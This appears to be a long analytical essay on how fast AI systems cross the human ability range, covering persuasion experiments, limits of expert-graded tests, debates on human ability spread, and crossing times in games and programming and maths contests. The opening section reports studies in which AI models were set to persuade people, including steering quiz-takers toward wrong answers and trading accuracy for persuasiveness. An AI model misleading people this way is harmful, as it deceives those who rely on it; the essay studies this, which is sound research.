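Larger experiments followed in 2025, though most also measured opinions. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the topic before and after. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and politics. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents 64% of the time, leaving out ties. A chess player rated about 100 points above an opponent would do equally well. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage.

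*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports conversations between nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The same changes tended to make their claims less accurate. Ordinary models were therefore much less persuasive than a model can be, but the experiment doesn't show how skilled human persuaders compare.

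*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which being misled cost people money. Participants took a quiz that paid for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the goal was a wrong answer, Claude succeeded about 46% of the time and human persuaders about 35%. Quiz takers' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with Claude and 8 with human persuaders.

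This counts against the prediction, but only a little. The stakes were small, and the people who gave wrong quiz answers thought they were helping themselves. Getting someone to do something they know will hurt them is very different. The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard but were not professional salespeople or fraudsters, so the result doesn't show that AI outperforms trained humans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind the models of late 2026.

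Unlike forecasting, persuasion has no formula for its limit. The limit depends on human weaknesses, as it does in chess at piece odds. An AI that could try many approaches on many people might find weaknesses that no human persuader knows about.

### When people hold the answer key

A separate limit applies when experts decide which answers are right. David Manheim illustrates this with chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. Suppose researchers in 1970 had measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. The grades would have worked well for decades, because programs that made fewer obvious mistakes were better. By the late 1990s, grandmasters would sometimes have marked winning moves as errors, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless.

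Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions, the experts' answer key is right 90% of the time, and a system's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. The system and the key agree when both are right or both are wrong.

| System | Answers that are truly right | Answers that match the key |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Better system, with unrelated mistakes | 95% | 86% |
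| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| Copy of the experts, including their mistakes | 90% | 100% |

The perfect system makes no errors, yet it scores only eight points more than another expert and ten points less than the copy. Training a system to match the key would make the system worse. The tests of research judgment that count every disagreement with scientists as an error have the same problem.

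Manheim imagines an AI that sees cancer on a scan where no doctor can. The test counts this as a false alarm. If the patient is diagnosed a year later, the diagnosis shows that the AI was right, but people learn this only if somebody goes back to check. Treatments are even harder to judge, because if doctors reject an unusual prescription that looks wrong, nobody finds out whether it would have worked better.

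Manheim adds that perfect scores, now common in mathematics and programming contests, hide headroom too.

### Tasks with results that people can check

The limits of human grading don't apply to tasks whose results can be checked objectively. The rules of a game determine who won, so matches between programs can show which is stronger even when no person understands their moves. People can time a program, measure a delivery route or have a computer check a proof. Forecasts can also be checked, because the event either happens or doesn't, but chance means it takes a long time to distinguish good forecasters from slightly better ones.

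The results of some tasks can be only partly checked. Accident rates can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, but Manheim points out that the cars have to obey speed limits, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. In medicine, researchers could follow up cases where an AI and doctors disagreed, or randomly assign patients to the AI's treatment or the doctors'. These methods would measure patients' health rather than the AI's agreement with doctors, but they take years, and a trial is hard to justify when doctors believe one treatment is harmful.

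Many valuable kinds of work have no clear measure of quality. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal filings, where there is no single correct answer and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. A court's decision is some evidence of a filing's quality, but it also depends on the facts of the case and the judge. The clear examples of machines surpassing people therefore come mostly from games, mathematics and other tasks with checkable results. In work that only experts can grade, the lack of such examples is weak evidence that people are close to the best possible performance, because we might not notice if a machine had surpassed them.

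## Why people differ, and whether that says anything about machines

Human brains are very similar, yet some people produce ten times as much as others in the same job. Those who focus on the similarity of brains conclude that AI will go from the level of the least able person to that of the most able almost at once. Others expect this to take a long time because people's results are so unequal.

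### Yudkowsky's narrow range

The first view goes back to *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He puts the village idiot right next to Einstein on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and minds far beyond ours. We usually picture the two at opposite ends because other people are the only minds we deal with. Yudkowsky calls the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs", since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences.

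Yudkowsky also thinks Einstein was far from the limit. Human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over how to share the meat, and people need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) adds a timeline to the essay, which doesn't say how fast AI will improve. It imagines an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030. On Yudkowsky's scale, that AI might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to cover this distance.

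Having the same brain parts is weak evidence that two minds are close in ability. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias points out that mice have the same three parts. The reader meant this to support Yudkowsky, but it shows that brains with the same parts can differ enormously in ability, since mice can't do physics.

The distances also depend on the scale. One crude measure, the encephalisation quotient, compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Slate Star Codex gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans three times as high as chimpanzees. But if we subtract instead of dividing, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger, at 5 points against 2.

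### The reply from AI Impacts

AI Impacts compares what people can do rather than how their brains are built. On most tasks, people range from complete failure to mastery. People's paintings, for example, range from ones that are hard to tell from a monkey's to ones that are hard to tell from a photograph. Mediocre performers are often far below the best, as in scientists' output and Putnam scores. Machines also took decades to pass through the human range in several board games.

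This reply shows that the range is wide on the tasks people choose to measure, but those are mostly tasks on which people differ. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that intelligence tests leave out the huge number of tasks that almost everyone can do, and those that nobody can. A test that included recognising faces and following a conversation would make people look much more alike.

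Small differences between people can also produce very large differences in output. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared people on many physical and mental measures, and found that the best of a thousand usually outdid the worst by a factor of only two or three. When a job has many steps, as in Shockley's model of science, advantages of that size multiply. Brains could therefore be nearly alike, as Yudkowsky argues, and still produce widely different results, as AI Impacts argues.

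### The mutation argument

AI Impacts argues that the spread in human ability proves little about how hard it is to design a better brain. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them because people who carry more of them have slightly fewer surviving children. The number of mutations per person settles where these two processes balance. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will always differ in ability, however easy or hard it is to design a better one.

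A simple textbook model shows how this works. If each person gets U new mutations on average, and each mutation reduces the number of surviving children by a fraction s, then

average number of mutations per person = U / s

standard deviation = √(U / s)

Suppose U is 1 and s is 1%. People then carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with an SD of 10. If every mutation does equal damage to ability, someone with 70 is three SDs above average and someone with 130 is three SDs below, even though both have the same brain design.

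Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares this to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can do hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Someone who builds a car from scratch and gets it to two miles per hour has matched the slowest rocket car but is nowhere near the fastest. Repairing the broken rocket car might take only an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done, whereas the home-made car might need two centuries of engineering.

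This is a good objection to the idea that AI must pass quickly through the human range because human brains are similar. An AI that performs as badly as an impaired person wouldn't necessarily perform like a genius after a few repairs.

The argument has several weaknesses. Slate Star Codex objects that it doesn't explain why the gap between a mouse and an average person seems so much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. One possible answer is that the second gap is larger than it seems. On an invented scale, mice might score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Faults could then make people much worse than Einstein without bringing them near a chimpanzee's score, and an AI improving at a steady rate would spend most of its time within the human range.

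Mutations that damage the whole brain also can't easily explain specific talents. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that general faults, such as poor connections between brain cells, should make people worse at nearly everything. Yet some people are bad at mathematics and brilliant in other fields.

Grace allows one exception. If the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement, the spread would be some evidence of that difficulty. Nobody has shown that the two are related.

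A commenter on Grace's post asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of an existing design. Grace replied that it would be strange for developers to have a good design and only broken copies of it. This reply looks weaker now than in 2015, because developers often find abilities in a finished AI model that it didn't show at first. In Hackenburg's persuasion experiments, for example, better instructions alone made models more persuasive. Some AI models may therefore perform worse than their design allows, as a broken copy would.

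The mutation argument also gives some reason to expect headroom above human level. In the example above, someone with no harmful mutations would be ten SDs above average, higher than anyone who has ever lived. If the average were 25 mutations instead of 100, they would be five SDs above average, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. These numbers are invented, but *Scaling laws vs individual differences* reaches the same general conclusion, that a human brain without harmful mutations could do considerably better than the best people on record if mutations explain most of the spread. The argument is little help in predicting how soon AI will reach that level.

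### Where the differences come from

AI Impacts suggests that we could conclude more from the spread in human performance if we knew what causes it. For instance, if people became much cleverer by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest larger AI systems could gain a lot too. Practice, selection, inheritance, tools and luck all contribute to the spread, and a machine can take some of them further than others.

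**Practice.** *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* separates how well people perform from how fast they learn. Magnus Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so comparing him with someone who never plays mostly measures practice. The post argues that people with similar motivation and background knowledge learn at roughly similar rates. Even if this is only partly true, much of the range from beginner to champion comes from training.

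Machines can practice far more than people. According to the same post, AlphaGo played about 100 million games to reach Lee Sedol's level, while Lee had played about 50,000. At ten games a day, a person would need over 27,000 years to play 100 million games. But AlphaGo learned far less from each game. This much practice is also possible only where a computer can run and score attempts using few resources. An AI can't, for example, manage a million companies for ten years each to find out which decisions work.

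**Selection.** The members of a profession are mostly people who were good enough to get in. AI developers can select too, by training many versions of a model and keeping the best, but the returns diminish quickly. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates is about 3.2 SDs above average and the best of a million about 4.9. A bigger advantage is that developers can run a thousand copies of their best model, which no company can do with its best engineer.

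**Inherited differences.** Brain size explains only a small part of the human spread. In a sample of 46 men that Slate Star Codex cites, the largest brain was about 1.4 times the size of the smallest. AI models seem to need much larger increases in size to improve clearly. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* therefore suggests that people differ more in how well their brains work, for example in how much random noise disturbs the signals between cells.

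Machines can grow far beyond the range of human brain sizes, but human data are a poor guide to how much they would gain from the extra size. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* starts from the finding that people with 12% larger brains have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would add 6 SDs. But this extends a weak correlation far beyond the size of any human brain. Part of the correlation may also have other causes, since ageing, for instance, both shrinks the brain and lowers IQ.

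Inherited differences also don't limit how skilled a whole population can become. A passage quoted on Isegoria gives the example of basketball, where genes might seem to explain 75% of the differences between players, yet the present generation is far more skilled than the last. Go professionals similarly improved after AlphaGo.

Much of the gap between the fastest and slowest programmers in the 1968 experiment came from the languages and systems they used. AI can use tools faster than people and can do arithmetic directly, but people can use most of the same tools. So a fair estimate of a machine's lead compares the machine with a person who has a computer.

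People's results differ partly because of luck. A machine can't be reliably luckier than a person, but it can make more attempts. If someone can check the results, as with proofs or fast programs, an AI can try a thousand approaches and keep the one that works. In forecasting, nobody can pick out the best of a thousand forecasts until the event has happened.

Practice, size and the number of attempts are easier to increase in a machine than in a person. Increasing them helps less on tasks where performance has a low ceiling or where there is little for a machine to practise on.

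### The supergenius argument

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small changes near the top of the human range have large effects. In 1905, while working full time in a patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in packets, explained the jittery motion of tiny particles in a liquid, and published special relativity. He completed general relativity ten years later. The post argues that Einstein was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, but achieved far more. His brain also didn't need three times as much training as theirs. An AI near this level might therefore improve suddenly after a small change to its design or training, even if the AI didn't help make that change.

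The argument assumes that Einstein's advantage in ability was small, but we can't measure that advantage separately from his achievements. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a billion people is typically only about 0.15 standard deviations ahead of the second best. But we have little evidence about the shape of the curve that far from the average. Einstein's advantage may have been large, or it may have come from interests and working habits that intelligence tests don't measure.

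Being first also makes a small advantage look larger. One commenter objects that Einstein discovered so much because he was slightly ahead of everyone else while those discoveries were still available. Physicists who would have made them a few years later got no credit. Another commenter notes that there are more highly intelligent researchers today but no similar run of breakthroughs, perhaps because the easier discoveries are gone. Someone suggests in reply that breakthroughs also require a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas, which may still be rare.

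Difficult problems can produce the effect without anything unusual happening in the brain. Suppose that a small gain in ability multiplies the odds of solving any problem by 11:

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Increase in problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 times |
| 10% | 55% | 5.5 times |
| 50% | 92% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 times |

The same gain in ability makes a large difference on problems that are almost out of reach and little difference on easy ones. So an AI that improves steadily could suddenly start to solve problems that no one had been able to solve, as happened in mathematics in 2026. This is the most convincing part of the supergenius argument, but it doesn't show that the improvement itself would be sudden or cheap.

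The post also admits that Einstein's case may not carry over to AI. Evolution may have given people capable brains but tuned most of them for survival instead of abstract reasoning, so a small change in the tuning could produce a great physicist. A commenter points out that AI developers already tune their models for mathematics and science. They may therefore have little left to gain from such a change.

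### The human spread measured in computing power

By one estimate, the human spread corresponds to about a hundredfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

This estimate compares two curves, one showing how AI models' success rates rise with effective compute and the other how people's rise with IQ. AI models typically go from a 10% to a 90% chance of success on a given test when developers increase effective compute about tenfold. On human intelligence tests, the chance of answering a typical question correctly goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves are equivalent, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points. Nearly everyone is within three standard deviations of the average, between IQ 55 and 145. That 90-point range then corresponds to 90/50, or 1.8, orders of magnitude of effective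 compute, a factor of about 63.

The match between the curves is the weak point. AI models are good at some questions that people find hard and bad at some that people find easy, so their scores may rise more slowly than a person's would if all of that person's abilities improved together. A tenfold increase could plausibly be worth anywhere from 25 to 100 IQ points, so the human range could correspond to a factor of anywhere from 8 to 4,000.

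Redwood Research estimates, mainly from exam and contest results, that a tenfold increase corresponds to about 1.2 SDs. At that rate, covering the six SDs from the bottom of the range to the top would take a 100,000-fold increase.

Both estimates also assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar claim in February 2025, which just a tourist's *Intelligence = log(Compute)* summarises as saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But effective compute may not be a stable unit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a possible algorithm that is worth a doubling of compute in small training runs and a thousandfold increase in very large ones. The number of orders of magnitude between two levels of ability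 would then depend on the size of the training run used to measure it.

Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that pace, crossing a range of 1.8 orders of magnitude would take about a year and a half, and crossing a range of five would take a little over four years. Both are far longer than the single day in Slate Star Codex's example and far shorter than the 49 years machines took in chess.

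## How long machines took to cross the human range

The 49-year figure for chess comes from a series of case studies in which AI Impacts dated when machines reached beginner level on several tasks and when they caught up with the best people. The table's entry for limit hold'em comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by that series.

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
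|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the human record, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| Checkers | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below a specialist, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |
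| Limit hold'em | Better than average, 1997 | Almost perfect play, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | Median untrained person, 2012 | Best trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |

Only the chess and Go rows clearly run from beginner level to past the best person. The other rows start above beginner level, stop before passing the best person, or have a doubtful date at one end.

### How good the dates are

The starting date for chess depends on a chart in a 1999 book by Hans Moravec, which puts a machine at about 800 rating points in 1957. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source for the number. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 points around 1950, years before Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, the first that could play a complete game. Bernstein's program was probably the machine on Moravec's chart. If so, the first program to play complete games was already as good as a human beginner.

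The start could also reasonably be dated later. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that MacHack IV, the first program to play in a tournament, drew one game and lost four, ten years after Bernstein's program. Counting from that tournament, the crossing took 39 years. The end date is more certain. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, above the highest human rating up to then, Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show that it would have had the higher rating.

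For checkers, AI Impacts relied mostly on Wikipedia and found discrepancies between Wikipedia's accounts. Part of the evidence that Arthur Samuel's program had reached beginner level by 1956 is that IBM's share price reportedly rose after the company showed the program to shareholders. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. That makes Chinook about as good as the best human, but not clearly better.

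The early record for Go is even less complete. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dated the first program to 1968 but did not find out how well it played. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so the estimates of their levels are informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. Programs were better than beginners by 1987 and could have passed that level at any time since 1968, so crossing the human range took between 30 and 49 years.

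The end date for Go has to be inferred, because AlphaGo played only three games against Ke Jie in May 2017, winning all of them. That October, DeepMind reported that a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The newer version should therefore beat Ke more than half the time if the May version could beat him in more than 11% of games, which it very probably could, having just won three in a row. This assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another, and the attacks on KataGo show that this assumption can fail.

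StarCraft is a real-time war game. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dated the start of the crossing from private conversations with people who write programs for the game. The crossing also begins in the original game but ends in its sequel, where DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. Komincz seems to have finished about 13th in that year's championship series.

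Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). A later version could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019). The best players are in the remaining 0.2%, so AlphaStar had not clearly crossed the human range even then.

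Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives a crossing time of about ten years, but the dates on the page are 20 years apart. The comparison uses sensitivity, the share of diseased cases a reader detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases a reader clears.

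| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average specialist | 82% | 95% |
| Program, 1996 | 88% | 84% |
| Program, 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Program, 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93% |

The programs of 2007 and 2013 look worse overall than the one from 1996, presumably because the studies used different photographs. The same problem affects the comparison between 1996 and 2016. The 1996 program already performed close to a specialist's level, so the 20 years cover only a small part of the human range.

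### Moving the lower end

A higher starting point shortens some crossings proportionally more than others. In chess, Ken Thompson's machine Belle had reached a professional's rating of roughly 2200 by the early 1980s, so the last third of the range took more than 20 of the crossing's 49 years.

In Go, the last step was much quicker. AlphaGo beat the European champion in 2015 and the world's top-ranked player less than two years later, in May 2017, whereas programs had taken decades to get from beginner level to the European champion's. But the last step was also short, probably less than three of the more than 30 handicap stones between a complete beginner and the best professionals. Counting from 1987 instead of 2015, machines took 30 years to pass the best humans.

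For ImageNet, the estimated crossing time depends more on the choice of people than on the choice of year. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the start of the crossing to 2013, when programs made about twice as many errors as the trained annotator. It treats the annotator's 5.1% error rate as average human performance, and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when the error rate had fallen to about half that. This puts the annotator in the middle of the human range instead of at the top, and the crossing takes four years instead of three. The winner of the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, had an error rate of 28%, worse than any of AI Impacts' five volunteers. Programs therefore took about five years to go from worse than the worst volunteer to better than the annotator.

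The length of a crossing also depends on which event marks its upper end. The 18-year figure for limit hold'em runs until Cepheus played almost perfectly, but Polaris had already narrowly beaten a team of professionals in 2008. If the crossing ends with that win, it took 11 years.

### Rating points per doubling

In games, each doubling of computing power has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points. If r is the gain per doubling, then increasing computing power from C₁ to C₂ gives

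rating gain = r × log₂(C₂ / C₁)

Thompson and colleagues explain why chess might work this way. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means examining a million, so searching two turns further takes a hundred times as much computing power. If each extra turn improves a program's play by a similar amount, steady progress requires exponential growth in computing power.

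| Measurement | Points per doubling | Score against the same program with half the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Deep Blue team's planning estimate | 60 | 59% |
| Chess programs, 1957 to 2019 | 73 | 60% |
| Stockfish, from 1 minute per game to 8 | 73 | 60% |
| Stockfish, from 10 seconds per game to 80 | about 130 | 68% |
| Go programs since 1990 | 74 | 60% |
| Hex, by training computation | about 150 | 70% |

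The historical figures for chess and Go come from Thompson and colleagues, who compared programs' ratings with the computing power they used. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. These figures probably overstate the effect of computing power, because programmers' methods improved over the same period. Thompson and colleagues cite a study suggesting that a modern chess program running on a 1994 home computer would have matched Kasparov, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so in 1997.

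The Stockfish rows avoid this problem because the same program plays both sides. They come from *Useful data*, a copy of the Stockfish project's notes, which reports tests where the developers gave one side eight times as much time, including the small extra allowance per move. The gain per doubling of time was almost twice as large at the faster speed as at the slower one. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a study of research productivity, uses a value for Stockfish that works out to 99 points per doubling.

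So the gain is only roughly constant, and in chess it shrinks as play improves. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass estimates the gain at about 70 points in the past and almost nothing for today's top engines. Draws are a likely reason for the decline.

Hex is a cleaner test because it has no draws and researchers can compute perfect play on small boards. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. All learned by playing against themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did. Jones varied the networks' size and how long they trained, saved copies during training and had the copies play each other.

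On every board, the programs played no better than random after very little training. Their ratings then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation, or 150 per doubling, until they matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards. Reaching that level on the 9-by-9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

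Jones also describes a simple model that produces almost the same pattern. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as their opponent wins two thirds of the time, regardless of the number of draws, which corresponds to 120 rating points per doubling. On this model, training might work like collecting strategies and using the best one found so far, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

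*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites similar steady gains from doubling compute in Pentago and Connect Four. It points out that a constant Elo gain per doubling means the odds of winning grow as a power of compute. At 73 Elo points per doubling, for example, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

### From rating points to years

How long machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast computing power grows. The table uses a gain of 73 Elo points per doubling of computing power and the highest human chess rating, 2882.

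| Starting level | Doublings needed | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (800) | 28.5 | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| Average player (1500) | 18.9 | 38 | 19 | 9 |
| Professional (2200) | 9.3 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Grandmaster (2500) | 5.2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by chess programs grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. At that rate, machines would take 61 years to cross the human range from beginner level. They took 49, so either chess programs improved somewhat faster than this rate implies, or the starting rating of 800 was too low.

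The formula works badly for AlphaGo. Its approximate rating rose by 1,700 points between the version that beat the European champion and the one that beat Ke Jie. Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s, so AlphaGo made about 20 years of normal progress in less than two. At 74 points per doubling, that gain would have required about eight million times as much computing power, which DeepMind certainly did not add. Some of the 1,700 points may come from rating versions of AlphaGo against each other, but better training methods must explain much of the rest.

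### Contests and paid work since 2024

Since 2024, general language models have moved through parts of the human range in months.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Rating of 808, September 2024 | First in live rounds, March 2026 | Most of the human range |
| Informatics Olympiad | 49th percentile, 2024 | 98th percentile, 2025 | Range among selected students |
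| AtCoder finals | Second in one division, 2025 | First in both divisions, 2026 | Top of the human range |
| ICPC | | 12 of 12 problems, 2025 | Pass mark |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points, 2024 | 42 of 42 points, 2026 | Top of the range, then a pass mark |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | Pass mark |

Codeforces ratings come closest to measuring a full crossing. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, September 2024) gave GPT-4o a rating of 808, below the level of a typical newcomer, and the reasoning model o1 a rating of 1673. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, February 2025) reported 2724 for an early version of o3, about 1,900 points above the GPT-4o rating published five months earlier.

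*GrandCode* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) then described a system that came first in three live Codeforces contests in March 2026. Two were for lower-rated participants, but the third was open to all levels. The crossing took a year and a half, from GPT-4o's published rating to GrandCode's wins.

Machines took about four years to cross the human range in competitive programming if we count specialised programs. Li and colleagues note that AlphaCode, a DeepMind system built for programming contests, had a rating of about 1300 in 2022, already above newcomer level. That rating put AlphaCode ahead of 46% of competitors, while a lower rating of 1258 put OpenAI's o1-preview ahead of 62%. The two percentiles must be based on different groups of people, so they are a poor guide to progress over time.

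The ratings need some caution. OpenAI's ratings came from simulations of past contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that three leading models' ratings fell sharply in newer contests, and suggests that organisers may have begun choosing problems that are hard for models, to discourage cheating. *ALE-Bench* (2025) found a different bias in AtCoder's ratings for optimisation contests. These ratings reward a contestant's best results and barely penalise bad ones. Compared with people, OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% by rating but only the top 22.3% by average performance.

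AtCoder's annual finals are stronger evidence that machines have passed the best human programmers in contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division a year earlier. The AI also won the optimisation division, where the previous year's winner guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

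The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for school students chosen by their countries, so a contestant at the 49th percentile is already far above an average programmer. In 2024, OpenAI's system scored 213 points with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem and 362, just enough for a gold medal, with a limit of 10,000. In 2025, only five of the 330 human contestants did better than OpenAI's system.

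The other tests measure less of the human range. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. Like any perfect score, this result sets only a lower bound on the entry's ability.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that the best AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad rose from 28 points in 2024, which earned a silver medal, to 35 in 2025, which earned gold. In July 2026 AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV, so the test can no longer separate the best AI systems from the best students.

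The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that a client had paid a professional to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for the next two models in its table. The index compares agents with only one professional per project. It doesn't show how a beginner or the best freelancer would do, so it can't be used to calculate how long agents take to cross the human range.

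The pass rate also has no obvious human level. If two equally good professionals did the same project, a judge would presumably rate the second at least as good as the first a little over half the time, since ties count as passes. So an agent with a 41% pass rate might be closer to an ordinary professional than it first appears. But it could also do some kinds of project very well and fail others completely, which no professional hired for those projects would do.

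### Why recent crossings are shorter

All of these crossings took longer than Yudkowsky's picture of a narrow human range suggests, but the recent ones were much faster than those in chess, checkers and Go, partly because developers now increase computing power much faster. If effective compute grows 15-fold per year, as Redwood Research estimates, programs that gained as many rating points for a given increase in compute as chess programs did would go from beginner level to the human record in about seven years.

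Some of that growth comes from spending more instead of waiting for better chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. Chips had become about 100 times better, and DeepMind used about 75 times as many processors. Computing power also matters after training. OpenAI found that its reasoning models improved with more training and with more computing time on each problem. Growth from higher spending can't continue indefinitely, because each doubling costs more than the last unless chips keep getting cheaper.

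Training on human data lets machines skip much of the early learning. Early chess programmers had to write down what a good position looks like, while a language model is trained on textbooks, solutions and working programs before its first contest. This probably explains why models now often start well inside the human range. It explains the last part of the crossing less well, because few examples surpass the best people's work. GrandCode's developers first trained it on human solutions and then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many answers and learns from the ones that work. AlphaGo Zero passed the best humans without training on any human games.

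General models also carry skills from one task to another. In 2024 OpenAI fine-tuned a version of o1 for programming contests and used hand-designed rules to choose among thousands of its candidate answers. That system reached a rating of 2214, and o3 then reached 2724 without those rules. o3 also learned to test its own answers by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the results. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it did not train its later systems specifically for each competition. One model may therefore cross the human range on many tests, and the programming and mathematics results in the table are closer to one crossing measured several times than to separate examples.

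The choice of tasks makes the trend toward shorter crossing times look stronger than it is. Crossing times are known only for tasks on which machines have already crossed the human range. If machines reached beginner level on a task in 2022, a list made in 2026 can include its crossing time only if it was four years or less. Recent tasks that will take 30 years are missing, while chess, which took 49 years, started early enough to be included. The most recently started tasks on the list would have short crossing times even if the true times had not changed.

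Developers also concentrate on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found clear evidence that progress has been faster on three of four measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024. On those three, which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before 2024.

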